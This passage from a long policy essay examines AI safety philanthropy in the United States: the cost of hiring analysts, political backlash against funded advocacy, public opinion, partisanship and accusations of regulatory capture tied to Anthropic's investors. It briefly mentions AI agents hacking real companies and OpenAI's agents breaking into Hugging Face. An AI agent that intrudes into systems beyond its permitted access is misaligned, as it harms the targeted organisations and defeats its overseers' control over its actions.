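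Green-Lowe suggested that a medium-sized donor could hire a professional analyst to make such checks, for about three months at around $50,000, and thought this could make sense for a donor giving $100,000 if the chosen grant did twice as much good. At that size the donor only breaks even, because half the money goes to the analyst. A donor with $500,000 would have $450,000 left after paying the analyst, and a grant twice as good would be worth $900,000 of ordinary giving. Even a grant 20 per cent better would cover the fee. Smaller donors could split the cost, provided they agreed beforehand to read the same report and make up their own minds.

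## Does funded advocacy provoke a backlash?

A grant to a good advocacy group can still do harm if it provokes opposition. This harm is r in the earlier formula for an advocacy grant, and it takes three forms. Opponents can attack funders and the groups they fund through bad publicity, legal demands or investigations. AI safety can become one party's cause, so that the other party resists it whatever the proposal. And a government can make policy worse, for example by scrapping rules it would otherwise have kept.

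Opposition counts as backlash only if the advocacy or its funding provoked it. If Nvidia would have fought a chip export rule anyway, its lobbying against the rule isn't backlash.

### Fellows, a British institute and subpoenas

The first prominent attack was on fellowships. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators who led on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for AI companies. Politico also listed $97 million in grants to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

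The critics it quoted were mostly academics and ethics watchdogs. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while valuing ideological diversity.

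The programme did not obviously lose its access because of the article. Several Senate offices defended their fellows, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired one full time. The same network of grants had also won some Republican sympathy. After hearing a RAND researcher and others testify, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

A year later Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, turned his attention to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the British research institute that Carrick Flynn had co-founded. The committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), says he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The law requires people who do political work in the United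 States for a foreign principal to register with the department.

The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, is narrower than the release suggests. Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered, and asked for three sets of documents for his own investigation. He objected to a conference GovAI was hosting with the British government, its comments on draft federal guidance, and its staff's meetings with officials. He never mentioned effective altruism or any of its donors. Much of the letter attacks European regulation and President Biden's AI order, so he mainly objected to the policies. The Justice Department has announced no case against GovAI.

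The attack that most clearly burdened its targets came from a company, OpenAI. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI sent subpoenas in 2025 to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation with no special interest in AI catastrophe. OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, whom it suspected of backing its critics.

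OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits asked about much more than Musk. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee and an annual income below $75,000, to name every funder, with dates and amounts. It asked Encode for all its communications about SB 53, and asked another group about SB 1047. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, then tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer refused him. Encode, which had three staff, would have paid thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees if lawyers had not worked for free.

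OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to uncover possible conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard procedure, according to The Decoder. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only proposed ways to harmonise it with other rules. His account explains the questions about Musk better than those about state bills. Still, the seven groups had opposition to the restructuring in common, and some of them did not lobby for AI safety laws at all.

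### The campaign against effective altruism

Trump's allies had built their case for about a year before the main attack. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had catalogued hundreds of groups favouring strict AI rules or a halt to AI development and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, as Fortune (2025) reported. The same month, the Washington Examiner attacked a journalism fellowship funded by technology donors.

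In September 2026 the administration officially took up the argument. Shortly after several AI company leaders, including Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for slower development, Trump called fears of AI a hoax. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Sacks had described groups linked to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy on social media.

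The coverage soon reached the funders. Fox News ran *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), which called Moskovitz a Democratic megadonor and linked Coefficient Giving to the campaign for AI rules. Coefficient had dropped the name Open Philanthropy ten months earlier, and Berger has said that the label "effective altruism" has "a lot of baggage", according to The Next Web (2026). The article included Coefficient despite its new name and its distance from lobbying.

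A memo then circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claimed that effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The memo's main targets included Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once ran Open Philanthropy. Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists.

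Others on the right attacked technical work. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, attacked METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It compared METR's evaluators to the experts who had advised social media companies on disinformation. It also criticised RAND and programmes that pay for AI journalism.

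Effective altruism drew criticism from the left too. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the movement gave Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

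### What the attacks have cost

Anthropic has lost some access to the president. Months before the memo, its staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". But Anthropic is a company, and the official blamed Amodei's personality rather than anyone's grants. There is no public account of officials refusing to meet a grantee because Coefficient funds it, although officials rarely announce such decisions.

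No federal investigation of a major AI safety funder appears to have become public by early December 2026, but the administration has gone after comparable donors. In May the Justice Department was investigating a nonprofit belonging to Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and large Democratic donor, according to Axios' *DOJ probe targets Hoffman nonprofit tied to Carroll case* (2026). The nonprofit had helped pay for E. Jean Carroll's lawsuit against Trump. Moskovitz resembles Hoffman in wealth and party, but AI safety grants have no such personal connection to the president.

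Advocacy groups also risk losing their tax exemptions. In August the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the exemptions of left-leaning groups and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterms. A protest letter from senators (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) lists the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations among the groups under review, and mentions unnamed "anticorporate" and labour-aligned organisations. The senators pointed out that federal law forbids senior officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and that a wilful breach carries up to five years in prison.

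Losing tax-exempt status would hurt an AI safety charity more than a 501(c)(4), because the charity's donors could no longer deduct their gifts and most foundations would stop giving to it.

FARA raises a separate problem for groups with foreign donors such as Tallinn, who is Estonian, and Buterin, who is Canadian. Foreign money alone shouldn't make an American group a foreign agent, since the group also has to act on the donor's behalf, but an investigation could be expensive even if it found nothing. Cruz argued in his letter that an institute loses the law's exemption for academic work once it does any political activity. People who register as ordinary lobbyists for a private foreign client are generally exempt from FARA, so a research institute that briefs officials may be more exposed than a registered lobbying group.

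Donors could reduce some of these costs fairly cheaply. If each of the seven nonprofits in the OpenAI case had needed $30,000 of legal help (an invented but plausible figure), a shared defence fund would have spent $210,000, less than one of Tallinn's larger political grants. Such a fund would matter most to groups like the Midas Project, which no insurer would cover.

### Would less lobbying have prevented the attacks?

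If lobbying causes the attacks, groups that avoid it should mostly escape them. The table lists the main attacks and the work that prompted each one.

| Episode | Work that drew the attack | Did the targets lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| Politico's reporting, 2023 | Fellowships and grants to think tanks | Mostly not |
| Cruz's letter, 2024 | A conference, comments on federal guidance, briefings | Cruz said that staff had lobbied officials in person |
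| OpenAI's subpoenas, 2025 | Opposition to OpenAI's restructuring | Some did |
| Criticism of Humans First, 2026 | A campaign aimed at conservatives | Yes, through a companion group |
| Trump allies' campaign, September 2026 | Calls for a slowdown, and the effective altruism movement | Some did |
| Foundation for Freedom Online, September 2026 | Model testing, research and journalism programmes | Mostly not |

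Cautious funders favour fellowships, research and think tanks, which appear in half the rows, so avoiding lobbying gave them little protection. It may have made the attacks milder, but we can't know what Trump's allies would have written if Coefficient Giving had spent $50 million on lobbying.

Humans First is the best example of advocacy that provoked its own backlash. According to *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in The Dossier, a hostile outlet, two employees of the Center for AI Safety set it up to reach conservatives worried about AI, without publicising their jobs at the Center. They later created a companion lobbying group. The Dossier pointed out that the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient and called the campaign a fake grassroots movement. The objection was more to the hidden connection than to the lobbying. The episode supports Coefficient's view that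 right-of-centre groups do better with right-of-centre funders. It also suggests that groups give opponents less to expose if they name their backers from the start.

Opponents make the same accusations against people who have no connection with effective altruism. In May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) blamed foreign money for opposition to data centres. It named the Shanghai-based American businessman Neville Roy Singham, the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation as donors. In June, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, drew on that research when he asked the Justice Department to investigate. Six House Republicans made a similar request in July in a letter from Rep. Gooden's office (2026).

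Opposition to data centres is a useful comparison because it has real local support. The Bitcoin Policy Institute itself counted at least 54 local bans or pauses on building them, and cited a poll in which Virginians' support for new ones fell from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in April 2026. Cotton accepted that people had valid concerns about energy costs. Campaigners still faced demands for an investigation, and two Democratic senators joined the criticism of a national moratorium. Senator Mark Warner called it "idiocy" because he thought it would help China. Anyone who proposes slowing AI can expect the same objection, whoever funds them.

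The order of events also suggests that policy was the main cause. Leading the Future launched before Public First existed, so safety groups' election spending cannot have provoked it. Leading the Future targeted Bores for writing a law, a reason that did not depend on his ties to safety donors. The September campaign followed public warnings from company leaders, who can get attention without a foundation's money. But funded groups had helped put SB 1047 and the RAISE Act on the agenda, and so helped start the conflict. Donors can avoid that opposition only by not seeking such laws.

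A donor deciding on a grant should count only the extra risk that the grant creates. Suppose a funder of research alone has a 10 per cent chance of facing an investigation that would cost it $50 million in lost work, and adding a $10 million lobbying programme raises the chance to 12 per cent. The total expected cost is then $6 million, but the lobbying adds only $1 million of it. If the funder instead spent the $10 million attacking the president's party in an election, and this raised the chance to 25 per cent, the added expected cost would be $7.5 million. Quiet lobbying and partisan election spending may therefore need very different values of r.

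### What the public thinks

The attacks have not persuaded most Americans that AI is safe. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 per cent believed AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The difference may come from the wording, since someone can be concerned about a risk they consider small.

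The AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, asked about the pace of development rather than extinction. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

A single poll can't confirm Forlini's impression that hostility to AI had grown since the administration began its campaign, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Even if worry did grow, the cause may have been other events that summer, when AI agents hacked real companies and the heads of the largest AI companies asked for a slowdown. The campaign's attacks may have had no effect, or even limited the increase a little.

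Concern about AI has also become less partisan over time. In a Pew Research Center survey from late 2021, about 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent. In the AP-NORC poll a year later, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast. The polls asked different questions, so their results don't form a single trend, but none of them suggests that Republican voters had dismissed the issue as a Democratic one.

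However, people who worry about AI in general won't necessarily support a particular law. A Republican who thinks AI is moving too fast may still prefer Trump's judgement to a federal regulator's, especially if Trump calls the regulator's supporters a left-wing cult.

### How AI safety could become a Democratic cause

The people behind the safety movement lean left. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, about 70 per cent of effective altruists described themselves as left-leaning. Moskovitz gives heavily to Democrats. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, a hostile advocacy group, claims that Anthropic's circle of investors, staff and donors has made more than $611 million in political donations, 99.8 per cent of them to Democrats.

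That percentage is doubtful, because it would leave about $1.2 million for Republicans, and Public First spent $960,000 on one Republican primary in Alabama. The count probably omits or predates much of the 2026 election money. But even a 90 per cent share would give Republicans a reason for suspicion. Coefficient's restraint about lobbying doesn't change that, because its main donor, Moskovitz, makes the gifts with his own money. He can reduce this risk only by giving less to Democrats, which would mean abandoning causes that matter to him for reasons unrelated to AI.

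The movement also has few Republican winners to point to after the midterms, since nearly all the Republicans Public First backed lost. By contrast, Curi reported that Leading the Future had endorsed more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans by October. Guardrails Alliance is moving toward a more partisan approach, since it wants Democrats to take up the issue.

Climate change was once a much less partisan issue. In a 2011 article, the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap compared ten years of Gallup polls. In 2001, about 60 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 the figures were about 70 and 29 per cent, and the gap had grown from 11 points to 41. The agreement between the parties' voters on AI today may likewise not last until 2035.

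Many scholars blame the partisan divide over climate change on industry money and conservative think tanks that cast doubt on the science. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula offered another explanation in *Party Cues in the News* (2021). Studying news coverage and opinion polls, they found that Democratic politicians had been prominent voices on climate change and that Republican voters reacted against them by becoming more sceptical.

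Both explanations fit parts of the AI dispute. The administration's campaign resembles the first, because officials are trying to tie the issue to an unpopular group. Guardrails' strategy risks the second, because it would make Democrats the main voices for AI rules. A donor who accepts Merkley and Stecula's account should worry more about who speaks for the movement than about how much it spends. A Republican governor, like the 17 who opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, may do more to keep the issue bipartisan than a large super PAC advertising campaign.

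Republican voters started out more worried about AI than Democrats, and many of them have local reasons to dislike data centres. Republican politicians who follow Trump on AI may therefore lose support among their own voters, a risk that was much smaller for those who rejected climate policy.

### Has policy moved the wrong way?

Trump's opposition to AI regulation came before most of the political money. He repealed Biden's AI order, backed the moratorium on state AI laws and signed the executive order against those laws before Anthropic made its first gift to Public First Action, so the 2026 election spending cannot have caused any of these actions.

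Earlier safety advocacy may have contributed to the push for preemption. Its supporters wanted to stop states from passing laws like SB 1047, a bill that safety groups had put forward. But the moratorium would have blocked most state AI laws, including rules on deepfakes and children's safety that other people had written. Technology companies would probably have wanted it even if no one had proposed a law on catastrophic risk. The attempt also failed in Congress, and state legislators have passed more laws since. On the evidence so far, safety advocacy has not prevented any rule that would otherwise have passed.

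The September campaign is too recent to judge in the same way. Forlini reported fears that it could break up the agreement forming between the parties on AI rules. An early indicator will be the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. If Republicans withdraw from that bill or refuse to join its successor in 2027, while Republicans in similar seats still support narrower AI bills on fraud or children's safety, the attacks on effective altruism will appear to have reduced support for broader AI rules. If Republicans cosponsor both kinds of bill in similar numbers, the campaign will have had little effect beyond embarrassing some donors. Congressional staff could also say, in confidence, whether a bill's association with safety donors came up when a member decided not to cosponsor it.

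## Is philanthropy-funded advocacy regulatory capture?

Trump's allies claim that the money behind AI safety groups serves Anthropic. The claim is useful to people who oppose regulation for other reasons, but it could still be true. If it is, donors who mean to protect the public are paying for regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public.

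### Where the idea comes from

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because a government can keep out their competitors. He pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not let any new company onto the main routes since 1938. He also found that the weight limits states set for trucks in the 1930s tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight too far for trucks to compete.

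Industries can win such rules because the gains go to a few companies while the cost is spread across the public. If a rule earns one company $100 million a year and costs 100 million customers $2 each, the customers lose twice as much as the company gains. But the company will hire lobbyists, and few customers will write to a senator over $2.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, added campaigners to this account in his article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists had moral reasons for wanting laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted the same laws because the legal shops had to close for the day. The two groups didn't have to cooperate to support the same laws.

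Yandle's better example for AI policy is the American clean air law of 1977. Environmentalists wanted less pollution from coal power stations. Eastern mining companies, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted a law that required every new station to fit equipment for cleaning its smoke. Power companies could have met a simple limit on emissions by buying cleaner coal from the west. The environmentalists were sincere, but the eastern mines gained from the way the law was written. AI safety campaigners can therefore be sincere and still contribute to capture. Whether they do depends on the details of the rules they support and who profits from them.

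### The accusation

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved AI companies from start-ups and free models. He added that a cynic would also count people paid by universities, think tanks or campaign groups to warn about AI.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he objected to calling Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download, the product of stolen technology, because American start-ups build on them. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

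In September, when AI companies asked for help to slow down together, Sacks told them to do it without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks thought an antitrust exemption would let them "form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would replace their ordinary liability for defective products.

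Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, makes the argument on financial grounds, writing that Anthropic cannot afford for the market to open up unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His warning is more credible than most because he owns Anthropic shares and would presumably profit from the oligopoly.

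Critics on the left worry that regulation will target the wrong harms. After the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others replied that talk of imagined future minds distracts from harm that companies do now, such as exploiting workers. By this argument, a company can welcome a law about runaway AI because it leaves the company's present business alone. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) criticizes Anthropic for opposing SB 1047 and then endorsing the much weaker SB 53. Lansing omits Anthropic's later, cautious approval of SB 1047, though the company gave it only after helping to weaken the bill.

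The capture accusation aimed most directly at philanthropy came from Bass (2026), in a popular style of X post that traces money between organisations. He claims that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and funds both the model-testing group METR and the Tarbell Center, which trains journalists to cover AI. In his account, the journalists frighten the public, the public demands regulation, regulation requires evaluators like METR, and everyone in the chain prospers if Anthropic does. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar accusation three days later.

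### The ties that exist

Several of the links are real. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article that values their stake at "billions" of dollars. The couple gave the stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, but their spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

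Bass may therefore be wrong that Good Ventures holds the shares, but his figure is plausible. He puts the stake at $500 million in early 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, roughly 24 times as much. A $500 million stake would now be worth at most about $12 billion, and probably much less, because Anthropic has since issued many new shares to other investors.

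Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic in spring 2022, weeks before Carrick Flynn, the candidate his super PAC supported, lost his election. The three donors who did most to finance AI safety and its early political work had therefore all invested in Anthropic. Buterin is an important exception among the large donors, since the fortune he gave the Future of Life Institute came from cryptocurrency.

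The personal ties are closer than the accusers usually mention. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Muehlhauser ran the foundation's AI policy grants while sitting on Anthropic's board, which he left in May 2024. Until December 2023, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, became a trustee in 2025. Both think tanks have received Coefficient grants, though the trustees hold no Anthropic shares.

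Coefficient funds Transformer, the Tarbell Center and Redwood Research. Redwood helped METR investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This means a group funded by early investors in Anthropic examined the worst known failure of Anthropic's main rival. But OpenAI invited Redwood to do it, and is very unlikely to have done so if it expected a biased report.

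The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points to a different problem. As more philanthropic money comes from AI shares, the budget for checking AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices. A crash could leave evaluators short of money when companies under financial pressure most need watching. Berger denied that his organisation answers to Anthropic, saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

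Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's "payroll" goes too far. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It does have a simpler interest in regulation, unrelated to Anthropic shares. If Congress requires outside evaluations, evaluators will get more work, more staff and more power. Auditors in any industry have the same interest, which is a good reason for someone other than evaluators to write the rules on evaluation.

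### Who would gain from the rules?

Regulation favours large companies when it costs every company about the same. A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20 per cent for a start-up with $50 million.

SB 53 largely avoids burdening small developers. Its main duties, including publishing a safety plan, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost $10 million, the smallest company covered would spend about 2 per cent of its revenue. Smaller developers have to report serious incidents only if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which few of them can afford. Amodei cited this exemption when he replied to Sacks in October 2025. He also said Anthropic would gain nothing from damaging start-ups, since many of them are its customers.

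Other rules would affect competition differently. The table gives the most likely effects.

| Rule | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans, with small companies exempt | Large companies that already publish plans | Large companies that don't |
| Licences for every developer | Companies with big legal teams | Start-ups |
| Limits on open models | Companies that sell access to closed models, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Start-ups that build on open models |
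| Stricter chip export controls | American AI companies | Nvidia and Chinese AI companies |
| An antitrust exemption for slowing down | Companies in the agreement, if they also use it to limit competition | Their customers |
| Compulsory outside evaluation | Evaluators | The companies they evaluate |
| A speed limit on the most capable models | Companies just behind the leaders | The leaders, including Anthropic |
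| A federal law that overrides state laws | All large AI companies | States that want stricter rules |

Anthropic would gain from several of these rules and lose from others. The speed limit is hard to explain as capture, since Amodei's proposed waiting period would give Anthropic's competitors time to catch up. But a leading company might also want a rule that stops others from overtaking it. Which effect is larger would depend on whether the rule limits how fast models improve or how capable they may become.

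Limits on open models fit Yandle's story best. A campaigner may want them because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it. A company that charges for its models may want them because it can't easily compete with a free one. Both would support the same bill, and the campaigner's arguments would help the company get it passed. A donor who funds advocacy on open models should therefore be more suspicious of company support than a donor who funds advocacy on incident reports.

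### Which companies fought the rules

Most of the large AI companies opposed SB 1047, their trade groups opposed SB 53, and OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz financed Leading the Future. If the industry were acquiring regulation in Stigler's sense, most of it would be asking for the rules.

However, a company can gain from a rule that the rest of its industry opposes. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A company that already meets a standard can ask the government to impose it on competitors, who then have to spend money that the company has already spent. This could explain Anthropic's support for SB 53, since the company was already publishing a safety plan. It doesn't explain why Anthropic asked for more than the legislature passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to critics in which Amodei said that the company had argued for a stronger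 version of SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically dangerous.

Amodei listed other decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delayed model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that someone could find an ulterior motive for each one. His support for chip export controls is the best example, because it may lose Anthropic some sales abroad but also slows down Chinese competitors. It is therefore weak evidence of his motives.

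The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 chip bill, had much clearer bootleggers, meaning supporters who stood to profit from it. Safety groups backed the bill to keep Nvidia's chips from China, while Amazon and Microsoft, which also backed it, wanted the chips. Neither motive makes the bill bad. A donor can accept help from companies that profit from a bill, but should check whether they have changed its details to suit themselves.

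Some of the accusers also have money at stake. Andreessen invests in start-ups that would have to follow new rules. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks still held at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. If a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, their arguments would be discredited too. A more useful test of the accusation is what funded groups do when Anthropic's interests and AI safety diverge.

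### When funded groups turned on Anthropic

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 offers such a test. Its limits on state laws and on the government's power to block models suited the company. According to Hashim, the bill would have required a federal court deciding whether to stop a release to consider the harm to the developer, but not the harm to the public from leaving the model available.

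Several safety groups attacked the bill within days. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which Tallinn's fund supports, said it made him "viscerally angry". Stanciuc also reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the easiest and cheapest audits. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published Hashim's article, in which he wrote that Anthropic looked to have put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. This criticism suggests that Coefficient's grants had not bought silence about Anthropic.

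The groups went further in November. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a Coefficient grantee, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The signatories include the heads of the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ControlAI, as well as Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, another Coefficient grantee.

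The timing matters as much as the wording. These groups will soon be competing for gifts from Anthropic's founders and employees, whose shares are worth far more than Moskovitz's. A group that wanted that money had good reason to stay quiet until after the listing. Moskovitz told the New York Times that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing", which would cost his nonprofit money if Anthropic did it.

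This evidence is limited because Sacks could reply that the groups attacked Anthropic for asking for too little regulation, and that the stricter rules they want would protect large companies even better. Licences might have that effect, but the measures in dispute in October would not. Independent evaluators and a lower bar for blocking models would have constrained Anthropic as well as its competitors.

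The signatories also include no one representing RAND, Redwood, METR or Americans for Responsible Innovation, which have closer relations with officials or AI companies than the campaigning groups do. Research institutes rarely sign such statements, so their absence proves little. METR has criticised the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, while agreeing that the risk was low. Still, the most outspoken critics tend to be campaigners, and the large funders have been less willing to support campaigning.

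The statement also has bootleggers among its supporters. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes the open models that compete with Anthropic's. Guillaume Verdon leads a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. They can't all dislike Anthropic for the same reasons as the Center for AI Safety. The coalition fits Yandle's model, but the charge against Anthropic may still be right.

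### Does a financial tie change what a group says?

The best evidence on this question comes from other industries. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economist Marianne Bertrand and four colleagues studied comments that companies and nonprofits sent to US federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. They matched the comments to grants from the companies' charitable foundations and found three patterns:

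- After a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, that nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company.
- Its comments were closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments on the same rule were.
- When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to what the company had said.

The study can't establish that the grants changed anyone's mind. A company may give to nonprofits that already agree with it, and the money then lets them say so more often. Either way, the agency is misled, because the nonprofits' agreement with the company appears independent.

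These findings apply most directly to companies that pay advocacy groups themselves. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are the clearest case on the safety side, and the money from OpenAI's president to Leading the Future is the equivalent on the other side. The findings apply less directly to Good Ventures, a foundation whose founders cannot take the profits from the Anthropic shares. But a rise in the share price gives their nonprofits more to spend. On a $10 billion stake, a rule that raised Anthropic's value by 1 per cent would add $100 million for grants. Extra grant money is a weaker motive than personal profit, but $100 million is more than safety groups and individual donors had spent in total on the 2026 races by October.

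Frequent agreement between Coefficient's grantees and Anthropic would be weak evidence of influence, because Anthropic's founders, Open Philanthropy's staff and many safety researchers knew each other and shared similar worries before the company existed. A researcher could get better evidence by applying Bertrand's method to AI. Federal agencies have asked for public comments on AI several times since 2023, and the dates of many Coefficient grants are public. If groups' comments moved towards Anthropic's after their first grant, and those of similar groups without grants did not, the accusers would have a much stronger case. The study would be cheap, but Coefficient would have a conflict of interest in funding it.

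Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked a related question in 2024, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry could capture American AI regulation. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned these channels of influence most often:

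| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Seventeen interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and experts who work on AI policy may share the field's assumptions. But the ranking is still relevant because Coefficient's grants work through several of the same channels. It pays for academic research, journalism training and people who help decide which AI problems officials discuss. If a company did this, the experts would call it a route to capture. Whether the same is true of Coefficient depends on whether its interests match the company's, which is why the shares matter so much.

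The experts' first worry, that capture leads to weak or missing regulation, would apply more obviously to Leading the Future than to any safety group. Their last worry fits safety groups better, because a Congress that hears mostly about catastrophic risk may write a law about catastrophes and leave out workers, privacy and discrimination. In that case the left's criticism would be right even if Anthropic's shares influenced no one.

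### Should rich donors steer public policy at all?

Donors who sold all their AI shares and funded only critics of AI companies could still face a second objection. Critics of large-scale philanthropy think it is undemocratic for a few rich people to have so much say over public policy, whatever their motives.

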